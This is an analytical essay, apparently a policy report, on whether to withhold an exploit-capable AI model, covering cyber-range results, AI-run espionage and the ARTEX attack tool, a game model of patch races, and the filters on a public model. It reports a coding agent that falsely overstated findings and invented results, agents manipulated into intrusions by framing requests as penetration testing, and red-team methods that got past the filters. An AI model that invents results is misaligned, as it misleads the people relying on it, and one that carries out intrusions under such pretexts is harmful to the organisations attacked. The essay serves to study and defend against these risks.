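The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed the institute's other range, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The first version had failed on that range, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In a separate set of tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. That set is now too easy to measure the model's limits.

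Confusion between versions of Mythos Preview also contributed to the dispute about hype. Some testers had only an early internal version, which scored close to GPT-5.5, and concluded that the model was nothing special. Epoch AI found that the stronger version, which Anthropic's partners received in April, was well ahead at developing exploits.

### What an undefended range leaves out

The model starts each range inside the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, no security software interferes, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so it can keep trying approaches until one works.

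In a well-defended company, security software may notice a strange program on an employee's computer and alert an analyst, who cuts the computer off and resets the employee's password. The intruder then has to start again. As an invented example, suppose a model can carry out all 32 steps, but each step has an independent 10% chance of getting it caught. It gets through unnoticed only about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). A model with a 2% chance of being caught per step gets through about half the time, but the two would score the same on a range without defenders.

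The AI Security Institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. It is now building ranges with active defences. Even the narrow conclusion covers many real targets, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. And the Hugging Face break-in in July reached a real company's live systems, partly through a previously unknown flaw.

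### The model or the software around it

Critics of withholding object that the targets were easy, but their more fundamental objection is that much of the ability to attack may lie outside the model. A model works inside a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results. Attackers could then combine a good harness with a weaker model, so withholding the strongest model would achieve less than its developer thinks.

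Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested how much a harness can contribute. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it, and searched it with copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The full system also included pattern-matching rules, test inputs the team had prepared by hand, and a standard tool that detects memory errors. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the team removed the handmade parts, the same model triggered none of the flaws. It pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and correctly identified the type of flaw for only one of them.

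The small model did hardly any of the work, so the difference between 9 out of 9 and 0 out of 9 is weaker evidence for the harness than it first appears. The handmade inputs and pattern rules accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the system also found the only flaw credited to the model. The experiment shows that conventional tools can find planted flaws, and that a tester who reports a single score may credit a model with work that other software did. It does not show that a good harness makes a weak model a substitute for Mythos Preview.

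Riegler and colleagues concede much of this. They had refined the harness over five versions against these same nine flaws, so they treat the perfect score as applying only to this target. They did not vary the size of the model, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models. They conclude that restricting access to models is necessary but insufficient. The experiment also covered only finding and triggering flaws, whereas Anthropic was mainly worried about complete exploits.

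Some of the other work they cite is more troubling for a developer that withholds a model. AgentFlow, a system that automatically redesigns harnesses, used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical. On a separate set of 89 tasks, changing only the harness raised one model's success rate from 20% to 80%. The browser search used a cluster of 192 specialised chips for seven days, which a government or a large criminal group could afford but a lone hacker probably couldn't.

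In its Firefox experiment, Anthropic changed the model and kept the task, and the number of exploits rose from 2 to 181. This was nearly the reverse of the experiment with the planted flaws. Anthropic's searches for unknown flaws used a simple harness and a prompt that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. Both sets of results make sense if the model and the harness each multiply what the other can do. A clever harness would then narrow the gap between a public model and a withheld one, but attackers who got the withheld model could improve its harness too. Measuring how much the gap narrows would require giving a public model the best available harness and comparing it with Mythos Preview on writing exploits for real software.

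A further, practical reply to the objection is that building a good harness takes expertise. The one in the planted-flaw experiment took specialist knowledge and months of design. A typical attacker with neither the harness nor the frontier model has very little to work with. Riegler and colleagues answer that governments and organised criminals can hire experts, and that a harness becomes widely available once somebody publishes it. Both points are fair, but the effect of a model like Mythos Preview depends on the attacker. It makes a skilled state team faster, while it gives someone without training an ability they had no practical way of getting before, unless a suitable harness is already free to download.

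### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-documented AI-run spying campaign used a model that was already on sale. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had got the model to do the work by presenting it as defensive testing.

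Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at a few decision points. Woodward and Rogoyski report that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. Most of the tools were unsophisticated and freely available. Outside analysts thought the novelty was in how the group coordinated them and how many targets it could attack at once.

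The figure of 80 to 90% measures the agent's share of the work, but much of an intrusion is routine, and the few decisions that people kept for themselves may have needed most of the skill. The campaign is good evidence that a public model could let a small team attack many organisations at once, but it gives little reason to think the model could do anything the team could not.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

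A year later, attackers had a ready-made harness. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems at its request to find weak points. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. The developer withdrew the program on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November.

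ARTEX has no model of its own. Users can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others. In an alert dated November 13, the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common in the attackers' installations it had analysed, with DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family far ahead. It attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when a user presents the work as penetration testing. Most of these attackers, then, were not using the strongest models on sale, let alone the ones developers had withheld. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's security team observed a group that stole access keys for AI models and used them to power its search for more keys.

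The best-documented case is an attack on ConnectWise, which provides backup services to other businesses. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, Microsoft said the group used ARTEX to attempt to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Some other reports described these attempts as successes. CyberScoop said the group reached that many, and one account of the FBI alert said it gained access to them all.

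In the busiest part of the campaign, between October 10 and 14, the group made more than 151,000 attempts to log in to 327 accounts at eight organisations, and Microsoft saw none succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. But using stolen credentials for an application that ConnectWise's customers already trusted, the group gained privileged access to cloud systems at several organisations, in some cases less than three hours after first targeting them. Most of its targeting failed. Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, reports Microsoft's caution that a successful login does not necessarily mean that anyone took data.

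Other ARTEX users did more damage. The FBI linked the program to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which intruders stole personal data on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike, a security company, said a Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

AI made these attackers faster and let them pursue more victims, but it did not give them new kinds of attack. Microsoft said that ARTEX relies on existing tools and techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). By default, the program also does not try to hide its activity, and its rapid bursts stand out in a network's records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the same of such tools in general, and warned that future ones may be harder to detect. The undefended ranges do not penalise a model for conspicuous activity, but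 in a real network such activity gives defenders a chance to catch the attack if someone is monitoring the network.

The most serious reports concern the US government. On December 4 the *New York Times* reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. China's embassy in Washington denied the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* gives a different list of victims: the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It says the attackers are unidentified and apparently used ARTEX.

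These breaches are weaker evidence for premise 1 than the choice of victims suggests. Officials have not publicly named the model, and the cases the FBI cited in November were the South Korean and ConnectWise ones. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* says it is unclear how significant the breaches were, and that ARTEX typically exploits known flaws that victims have not patched. Chinese intelligence services had spent about 15 years breaking into US government networks before ARTEX existed. Experts did find it unusual that so many intrusions succeeded in different places at once, which is what one would expect if AI mainly adds speed and scale.

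Several groups have been credited with the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, though who was first matters less than how common such attacks have become. An Israeli security firm credited suspected China-linked hackers who attacked Taiwan's government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*. In November, Google credited Russian-speaking hackers who used a different tool. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that their tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left plenty of traces.

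By November 17, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did, 177 of them from 2026. AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). It ran the whole attack alone in only 25 cases since 2023. Part of the increase from 2025 to 2026 may reflect greater attention, because the database covers published reports and security companies have become keener to look for AI and publicise it. The database lists AI use as confirmed in about half the cases, and the reports name the model in 119.

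Critics of withholding can argue from this record that attackers are doing well with cheap models and old flaws, so a system that can write new exploits would add little. Supporters can answer that attackers rely on old flaws because they cannot yet get such a system. The published cases fit both views, so they do not settle the matter. A run of break-ins at organisations that had installed every update, by groups with no history of finding their own zero-days, would be evidence for the supporters' view.

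For now, the laboratory evidence favours those who defend withholding. It shows a large gain in writing exploits, at least against weakly protected software, and many attackers have never had that skill. ARTEX also weakens the claim that a dangerous model is of little use without an expertly built harness. The program accepts almost any model, so its users could connect a stronger one as soon as they got access to it. Their main remaining obstacles would be the model's refusals and the developer's monitoring.

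## Why attackers may gain first when both sides get the same model

If a developer released a model like Mythos Preview to everyone on the same day, ARTEX users and the maintainers of the software they attack could start using it at the same time. According to premise 2, attackers would still gain first because they need fewer steps to benefit from it.

### The steps on each side

Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw, but an attacker then has to write an exploit and run it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. A model can help with finding, writing and testing, but it does little to shorten the wait, which depends on technicians, maintenance schedules and people who postpone updates.

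Defenders have to do far more testing than attackers. A patch can itself do harm, for example by crashing a hospital's workstations, so the software's maker has to check that the new version still works with everything that relies on it. An attacker whose exploit crashes the target can usually adjust it and try again, or move on to another target.

Shipping the patch gives attackers a second route. They can compare the old version of the software with the new one, a technique called diffing, and then write an exploit for machines that don't have the update yet. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) write in *The Oracle's Gambit* that getting from patch to exploit used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

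Which side gains first depends on how long each step takes and how much the model shortens it, not just on the number of steps. A defender's four quick steps can take less time than an attacker's two slow ones.

### Theories of disclosure

Long before language models could be used for hacking, economists studied a version of this problem when they asked how long someone who reports a software flaw should wait before publishing it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a planner who sets the waiting period and a software maker who decides when to release the patch. They found that the maker usually releases it later than is best for society, so the planner shortens the waiting period to speed up the patch. A longer waiting period did not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as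 switching off the vulnerable feature, the planner can make the waiting period even shorter.

On this account, a deadline is useful partly because it makes people work. Understanding AI noted that Anthropic gave no specific timeline for general release when it restricted Mythos Preview. Its partners therefore didn't know when their lead would end.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) treats a patch as a disclosure of the flaw it fixes. In the paper, users decide whether an update is worth installing, and a hacker looks for ways to attack them. Disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for zero-days. If searching is hard, the update may point the hacker to a flaw that nobody would otherwise have exploited. A public AI model that finds flaws makes searching easy, which strengthens the case for patching over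 keeping quiet. Landolt and colleagues start from this result and argue that if attackers will find the flaws anyway, controlling when each flaw becomes public no longer protects defenders, whose only remaining head start is a better model.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked more generally when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they could not have discovered the knowledge themselves, a good remedy exists, and they can spread it easily.

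By these criteria, software flaws are a good case for disclosure. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

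Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that publication favours defenders, as it often does with software flaws. They expected AI misuse to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are much harder to patch. That worry does not apply to a hacking model, which attacks software. But releasing such a model lets both sides find thousands of flaws, whereas publishing a single flaw gives defenders only one to repair. Defenders then have to test and distribute thousands of patches, and some devices have to be updated by hand, one at a time.

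### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt and colleagues combine the steps, the diffing and the release date in a game with three players. The AI developer moves first and chooses among three kinds of release:

- **Public release:** the defender and the attacker get the new model at once.
- **Head start:** the defender gets it at once, and the attacker gets it after a number of rounds that the developer chooses.
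- **Embargo:** both keep using the previous model.

The contest then runs for 48 rounds of seven days each. In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. Its chance of success depends on its model, and if it fails it can try again in the next round. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always succeeds, and the share of patched devices then rises by 11 percentage points a round, reaching all devices after about nine rounds. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and derive an exploit from it. In each round that the attacker uses a working exploit, the defender loses one point multiplied by the share of devices still unpatched.

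The developer then wants to maximise this sum:

Developer's payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of delay per round × rounds withheld from the attacker)

The defender's welfare is the negative of the damage, minus a small penalty for each action. The penalty for delay corresponds to b in the earlier formula, the benefit lost while people wait. Landolt and colleagues solve the contest for each possible window, working backwards from the last round, and pick the window with the highest payoff.

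They take the speed at which devices get patches from industry data, in which the software sector needs about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. No such data exist for the chances of success. The team had GPT-5.1, a language model, play five security experts with different specialisms, who estimated the chances from published benchmarks. The averages for Anthropic's two models were:

| Step attempted in one round | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
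|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Derive an exploit from the patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a 0.31 chance of success takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2 rounds. If both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker therefore needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds to get a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 ≈ 9.2 rounds to find the flaw and to write and test a patch, plus one round to ship it, for a total of 10.2. The averages below for other combinations are calculated the same way. The last column shows how often the patch ships at least one round before the exploit is ready, calculated from the same chances.

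| Models | Rounds until exploit is ready | Rounds until patch ships | Patch ships first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 38% |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | 25% |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 49% |

Giving everyone the better model speeds up both sides, but it increases the attacker's average lead from about 10 days to about three weeks. If only the defender gets the model, the patch ships about 11 days before the exploit is ready.

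The lead doubles because the panel judged that Mythos Preview had improved more at writing exploits than at writing or testing patches. If all the chances had risen by the same 40%, the attacker's lead would have shrunk slightly, from 1.5 rounds to 1.3. How much premise 2 matters therefore depends on which of a model's skills have improved. The panel's judgment about Mythos Preview is plausible, since Anthropic's Firefox experiment showed a very large jump in exploit writing.

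The averages also make the head start look more decisive than it is. Waiting times vary so much that, even with the head start, the defender ships a patch first in only about half of cases. Devices then take time to install it, and if the exploit arrives 1.5 rounds after the patch, only about a sixth of them have the update. The head start still reduces the damage, because the exploit works for a shorter time and on fewer machines.

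### Results, and Anthropic's 63 days

Landolt and colleagues solved the full game, with two flaws, for the release of Mythos Preview. The developer's best choice was a head start of 24 rounds, about 168 days. This lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under public release to 0.27 and improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 points. They assumed a penalty of 0.05 points for each round of delay, which comes to 1.2 points over the 24 rounds.

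They also compared five generations of models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, giving both sides the same model each time. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In their game, the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker but gains almost nothing when both sides get the same better model.

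To test how much the panel's uncertainty matters, the team redrew the chances of success 150 times for each step between generations, this time with a single flaw. Some head start was the best choice in 80 to 95% of draws, depending on the generation. For Mythos Preview, it was best in 95% of draws, and the median window was 12 rounds, or 84 days.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. (The software sector also takes 63 days to fix a flaw, but this is a coincidence.) The wait equals nine rounds of the game, well short of the 24 that the game gives for two flaws and at the low end of the 9 to 15 that it gives for one in most draws. After nine rounds, a defender with Mythos Preview has about an even chance of having shipped a patch for a given flaw, and few users have installed it. The wait was also shorter than the 90 days that software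 makers usually get to repair a single reported flaw.

That does not make Anthropic's release of Fable 5 premature, because public release in the game gives attackers everything the model can do, whereas Fable 5 came with safeguards meant to block that use. Attackers gain little from the release if the safeguards work, but the comparison with 24 rounds becomes more relevant if they fail.

### How far to trust the figures

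The chances of success are the weakest input. All five "experts" were the same language model, so they could share the same mistakes, and the disagreement among them probably understates the real uncertainty. Some estimates also seem to make attackers too slow. A chance of 0.29 a week means an attacker with Mythos Preview takes more than three weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit, but Landolt and colleagues write that this now takes hours. Anthropic's researchers got two Linux exploits from the model, each within a day. If attackers need only days to build an exploit while users still take two months to update, premise 2 is stronger than the game suggests.

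Landolt and colleagues varied each probability in turn. Those for writing and testing patches had the most influence on attack success and the defender's welfare, while those for deriving exploits from patches had the least. Better tools for testing patches could therefore help defenders a lot. Faster updating would also help. In the game, attackers stopped comparing patched and unpatched code to find exploits when every device got the patch within a little over two weeks.

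The recommended 168 days is less reliable than the general finding. The calculation becomes unmanageable with many flaws, so the team used at most three, and each side could work on only one at a time. Moving from one flaw to two doubled the best window from 12 rounds to 24. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but they also had many teams working in parallel, and the game provides no way to scale its result to that situation. The cost of delay is also an assumption. The team lacked data, so they tried a range of values and chose one where the length of the window was a real choice. Some head start was best across the costs they examined, but a higher cost shortened it. Landolt and colleagues accept that their results support a strategy and not a precise duration.

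Another problem is that the game favours a head start for nearly every model. For the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, the median window was 25 rounds, almost half a year, even though the panel gave o4-mini only a 7% chance of writing an exploit in any week. A rule that would have kept o4-mini from the public for that long does not single out dangerous models. The game uses the same damage per attack and the same penalty for delay in every generation, so it can support premise 2 but is little help in assessing premise 6, which compares the harm avoided with the benefits lost.

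The game also assumes that the attacker can get models only from the developer. Once real attackers get an equally strong model from a rival, the contest moves from the last row of the table to the middle one, and the rest of the window has drawbacks but no benefit. Commey therefore counts a head start as useful only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Shevlane and Dafoe, however, think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to take, rather than excuse a risky publication because another group will soon publish the same thing.

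The game's other simplifications bias its results in different directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. The attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores the resources an attack takes, so attacks are more frequent than they would be in reality. Patching is the only defence, although real defenders also watch for intruders, block suspicious traffic and disconnect machines. The length of the window has no effect on how hard the defender works. Arora and colleagues found that a deadline speeds up repairs, so a shorter window with an announced end might protect users better than the game implies.

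Despite these objections, releasing a new model to both sides at once probably helps attackers first, as long as old software contains many flaws that the model can find. Attackers can use an exploit as soon as it works, but a patch protects people only once they install it.

### Why defenders may win later

Carlini and colleagues, who defended Anthropic's decision, expect defenders to benefit more in the end. They point to the history of fuzzers, which test software with random inputs. When organisations first ran fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Today projects such as OSS-Fuzz use them to protect important open-source software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a comment published by DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic's caution had elements of a publicity stunt, but it also predicts that defenders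 will gain the advantage as coding agents improve.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a mathematical reason why a tool could help attackers first and defenders later. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows is then, on average:

Attacker's zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

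With 100 flaws, the results for equal effort on both sides are:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so giving both better tools lets the attacker find more zero-days, the flaws the defender has missed. The number of zero-days peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then falls as the defender misses fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions. A defender with few troops leaves gaps along the border where an attacker can concentrate, but with enough troops it can cover the whole border.

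In an old dispute over whether defenders should look for flaws, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that they gain little by it, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. Under the formula, his argument holds in the first row of the table, where the defender's work removes only one of the attacker's ten flaws, but fails near the bottom. A developer gives defenders a head start to raise D before A rises. If defenders have already found 90 flaws when attackers have found 10, the attackers are left with one zero-day instead of nine.

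Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that a flaw stops being a danger as soon as the defender finds it. The first assumption probably fails when both sides use the same model, because the model will tend to lead them to the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe say this overlap helps the defender, since a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero-day. But the attacker can keep using the flaw until people install the patch, so the two sides are again in the race that *The Oracle's Gambit* describes. Overlap helps defenders most when they search first or update quickly.

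Firefox offers some evidence that real software can be close to the bottom of the table. According to Understanding AI, most of Mythos Preview's successful exploits relied on just two flaws, and on a version of the browser without them the model generally got only partway. Fixing a few flaws in well-kept code can therefore stop many attacks. FFmpeg, a video library that is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, is less reassuring. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a vulnerability there that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years, though they thought it would be hard to exploit. A program has a finite number of flaws, but each better model can find more of them. Defenders could finish one search and have to start again with the next generation of models, so the difficult transition may recur several times.

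Defenders also have some advantages. The owner of a commercial program has its source code, and XBOW's tests suggest that Mythos Preview benefits from reading it. That advantage is limited, because attackers can read open-source code too, and Carlini and colleagues report that the model can work out exploits for programs whose source is secret.

Developers have a more lasting advantage because they can search new code for flaws before they ship it. If they remove a flaw at that stage, users have no patch to install and attackers have none to study, so defenders avoid the delay that otherwise puts them behind. There are early signs that automated defence can work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which competing systems found and patched flaws in real open-source projects without human help. They also recount that in July 2025 Google's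 Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known of the flaw, and defenders patched it before anyone exploited it.

These gains depend on defenders finding flaws faster than programmers add new ones, a condition Garfinkel and Dafoe attach to their forecast. AI makes that condition both easier and harder to meet. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little coding skill now use AI to write software, some of which ends up in the systems companies rely on.

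Many organisations have been protected, without knowing it, by how slow and expensive hacking is. Understanding AI explains that for about 20 years a well-funded group could probably have broken into most systems, but doing so often wasn't worth the time and money. A model that makes hacking less expensive exposes those systems immediately, while the repairs arrive one update at a time.

### Devices that nobody patches

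In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the patch reaches every device within about nine rounds of shipping. In reality, some devices never get it. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, the owner may not know that the device needs updating, or the equipment may be too old to run the new version. If one device in ten never updated, an attacker with a working exploit could keep doing a tenth of the original damage every round indefinitely. A head start would not reduce that damage, because it only changes how soon the patch ships.

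A patch can even make things worse for the owners of these devices, since it reveals to attackers a flaw that will stay open. During a head start, partners may ship thousands of patches, which attackers can study with whatever public model they have. Whether this is a net loss depends, as in Canann's game, on whether attackers could easily find the same flaws without help. If they could, they learn little from the patches. Otherwise, the patches protect owners who install them but increase the risk to owners who never update.

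Premise 2 is therefore truer of some defenders than of others. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who argued that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its capabilities. A company that runs a large website can repair it for every visitor at once, so it might keep pace with attackers even if both got the model on the same day. Under-resourced bodies with old systems face stronger attackers but cannot use the new defensive tools. They may need to disconnect vulnerable equipment, put it behind a filter or replace it. For a hospital with old scanners, that could take years, far longer than 24 rounds.

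## Can safeguards make a public version safe enough?

If a developer can offer the public a version that attackers cannot use for hacking, it does not have to wait for every hospital to replace its old scanners. Premise 3 is that no such version exists yet. Developers have more influence over whether this premise holds than over most of the others, because they build the safeguards. Anthropic ended its hold on Mythos-class models in June 2026 because, it said, its safeguards had become robust enough.

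### Why security requests are hard to filter

Suppose the volunteers who maintain an image library receive 200 reports of possible flaws in a month. They cannot fix them all at once, so they ask a model to write code that proves which flaws an intruder could exploit. A criminal who has scanned the library would send the same request with the same source code attached. The criminal could also copy any explanation that an honest maintainer would give.

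A filter that reads only the request cannot tell an attacker from a defender who asks for the same thing, so the developer has to choose how much security work to block. Few people with good intentions ask for ransomware, and explaining what a firewall does gives few attackers much help. Most professional security work, including finding flaws and proving that they are exploitable, falls between these cases. Allowing this work helps some attackers, but blocking it also stops the people who repair software.

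In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million security-related requests a week, 1,000 of them from attackers. Its developer can choose between two settings.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers' requests blocked | 80% | 99% |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 1% | 10% |
| Attackers' requests that get through | 200 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 99,900 |
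| Attackers' share of all blocked requests | 7% | 1% |

The strict filter stops 190 more of the attackers' requests and blocks 89,910 more legitimate ones, or about 473 for each extra attack request it stops. It is worth using only if a missed attack request does more than 473 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked legitimate one. A request for a working exploit against a bank's servers could easily do that much harm, but a request to explain a crash is unlikely to. Because attackers are so rare, nearly everyone either filter blocks is innocent.

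A developer can make wrong blocks less harmful by passing blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If the weaker model can do 80% of the blocked legitimate work, the break-even ratio falls from 473 to about 95. This makes sense only if the developer already accepts whatever help the weaker model gives attackers.

Attackers can also try again. If each request has a 1% chance of getting past the strict filter, 100 tries give them a 63% chance of at least one success. An attack that needs 20 successful requests would take about 2,000 tries, and a developer that monitors its accounts should notice nearly 2,000 blocked hacking requests. But this calculation assumes that each try is independent. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for most harmful requests, can use it to get all 20 requests through. Developers therefore worry much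 more about universal jailbreaks than about tricks that unlock a single task.

### One model in two products

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners. Both products use the same model, but Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5's filters detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. When a filter is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Companies that build on Fable 5 through its programming interface get a refusal by default, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

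The cybersecurity filter has two stages, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A probe first screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and both results determine whether the filter blocks the conversation. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards tasks in which the model acts on its own for many steps, because it expects large-scale abuse to take that form. It also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread across many requests.

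The switch to Opus 4.8 mainly takes away the ability to write exploits. In a standardised version of the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88%), while Opus 4.8 did so in 9%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 reproduced 84% of the flaws and Opus 4.8 78%. A maintainer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 can still get good help with reproducing a reported flaw, but much less with proving that someone could exploit it.

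The filter triggered consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. If so, premise 3 was false for Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic was right to stop waiting. The conclusion holds only as long as the filter withstands attempts to defeat it.

### Attempts to defeat the filter

The filter did very well against attackers who made no effort to hide. On ExploitBench, where a model has to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300, so the model could do some of the work before then.

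Anthropic then built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short hacking task, and could start over whenever the target blocked it. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple, and some were as ordinary as encrypting files on a remote server, so an attacker attempting a serious intrusion would probably not have the same 5% success rate against Fable 5.

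A public contest with prizes drew about 100,000 attempts by June 5. Two succeeded, each on a single simple task, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that contestants spent around 1,000 hours in total, or about 36 seconds per attempt, so most were quick tries. They attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5, and could not automate their attacks through the API. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

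Specialists got further in less time. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task before the launch. The institute was still adapting its methods, and warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models. The company Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an earlier bypass to the launch version of the safeguards. It then got Opus 4.8, running behind those safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

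Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. This is consistent with the institute's result, because Anthropic had blocked the well-known techniques but a skilled team could still find a new one.

Anthropic expected the filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. The filter failed within hours if one harmful answer counts as a failure, but it held against the institute until the launch if only a complete and reliable attack counts. The second definition is closer to the harm that matters, since an intruder needs the whole attack. But when Fable 5 launched, the institute was still adapting its attack to work on complete tasks, and an intelligence agency could keep going for months. The tests are therefore good evidence that Fable 5 is safe in the hands of ordinary criminals, but weaker evidence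 that it is safe in the hands of well-funded states.

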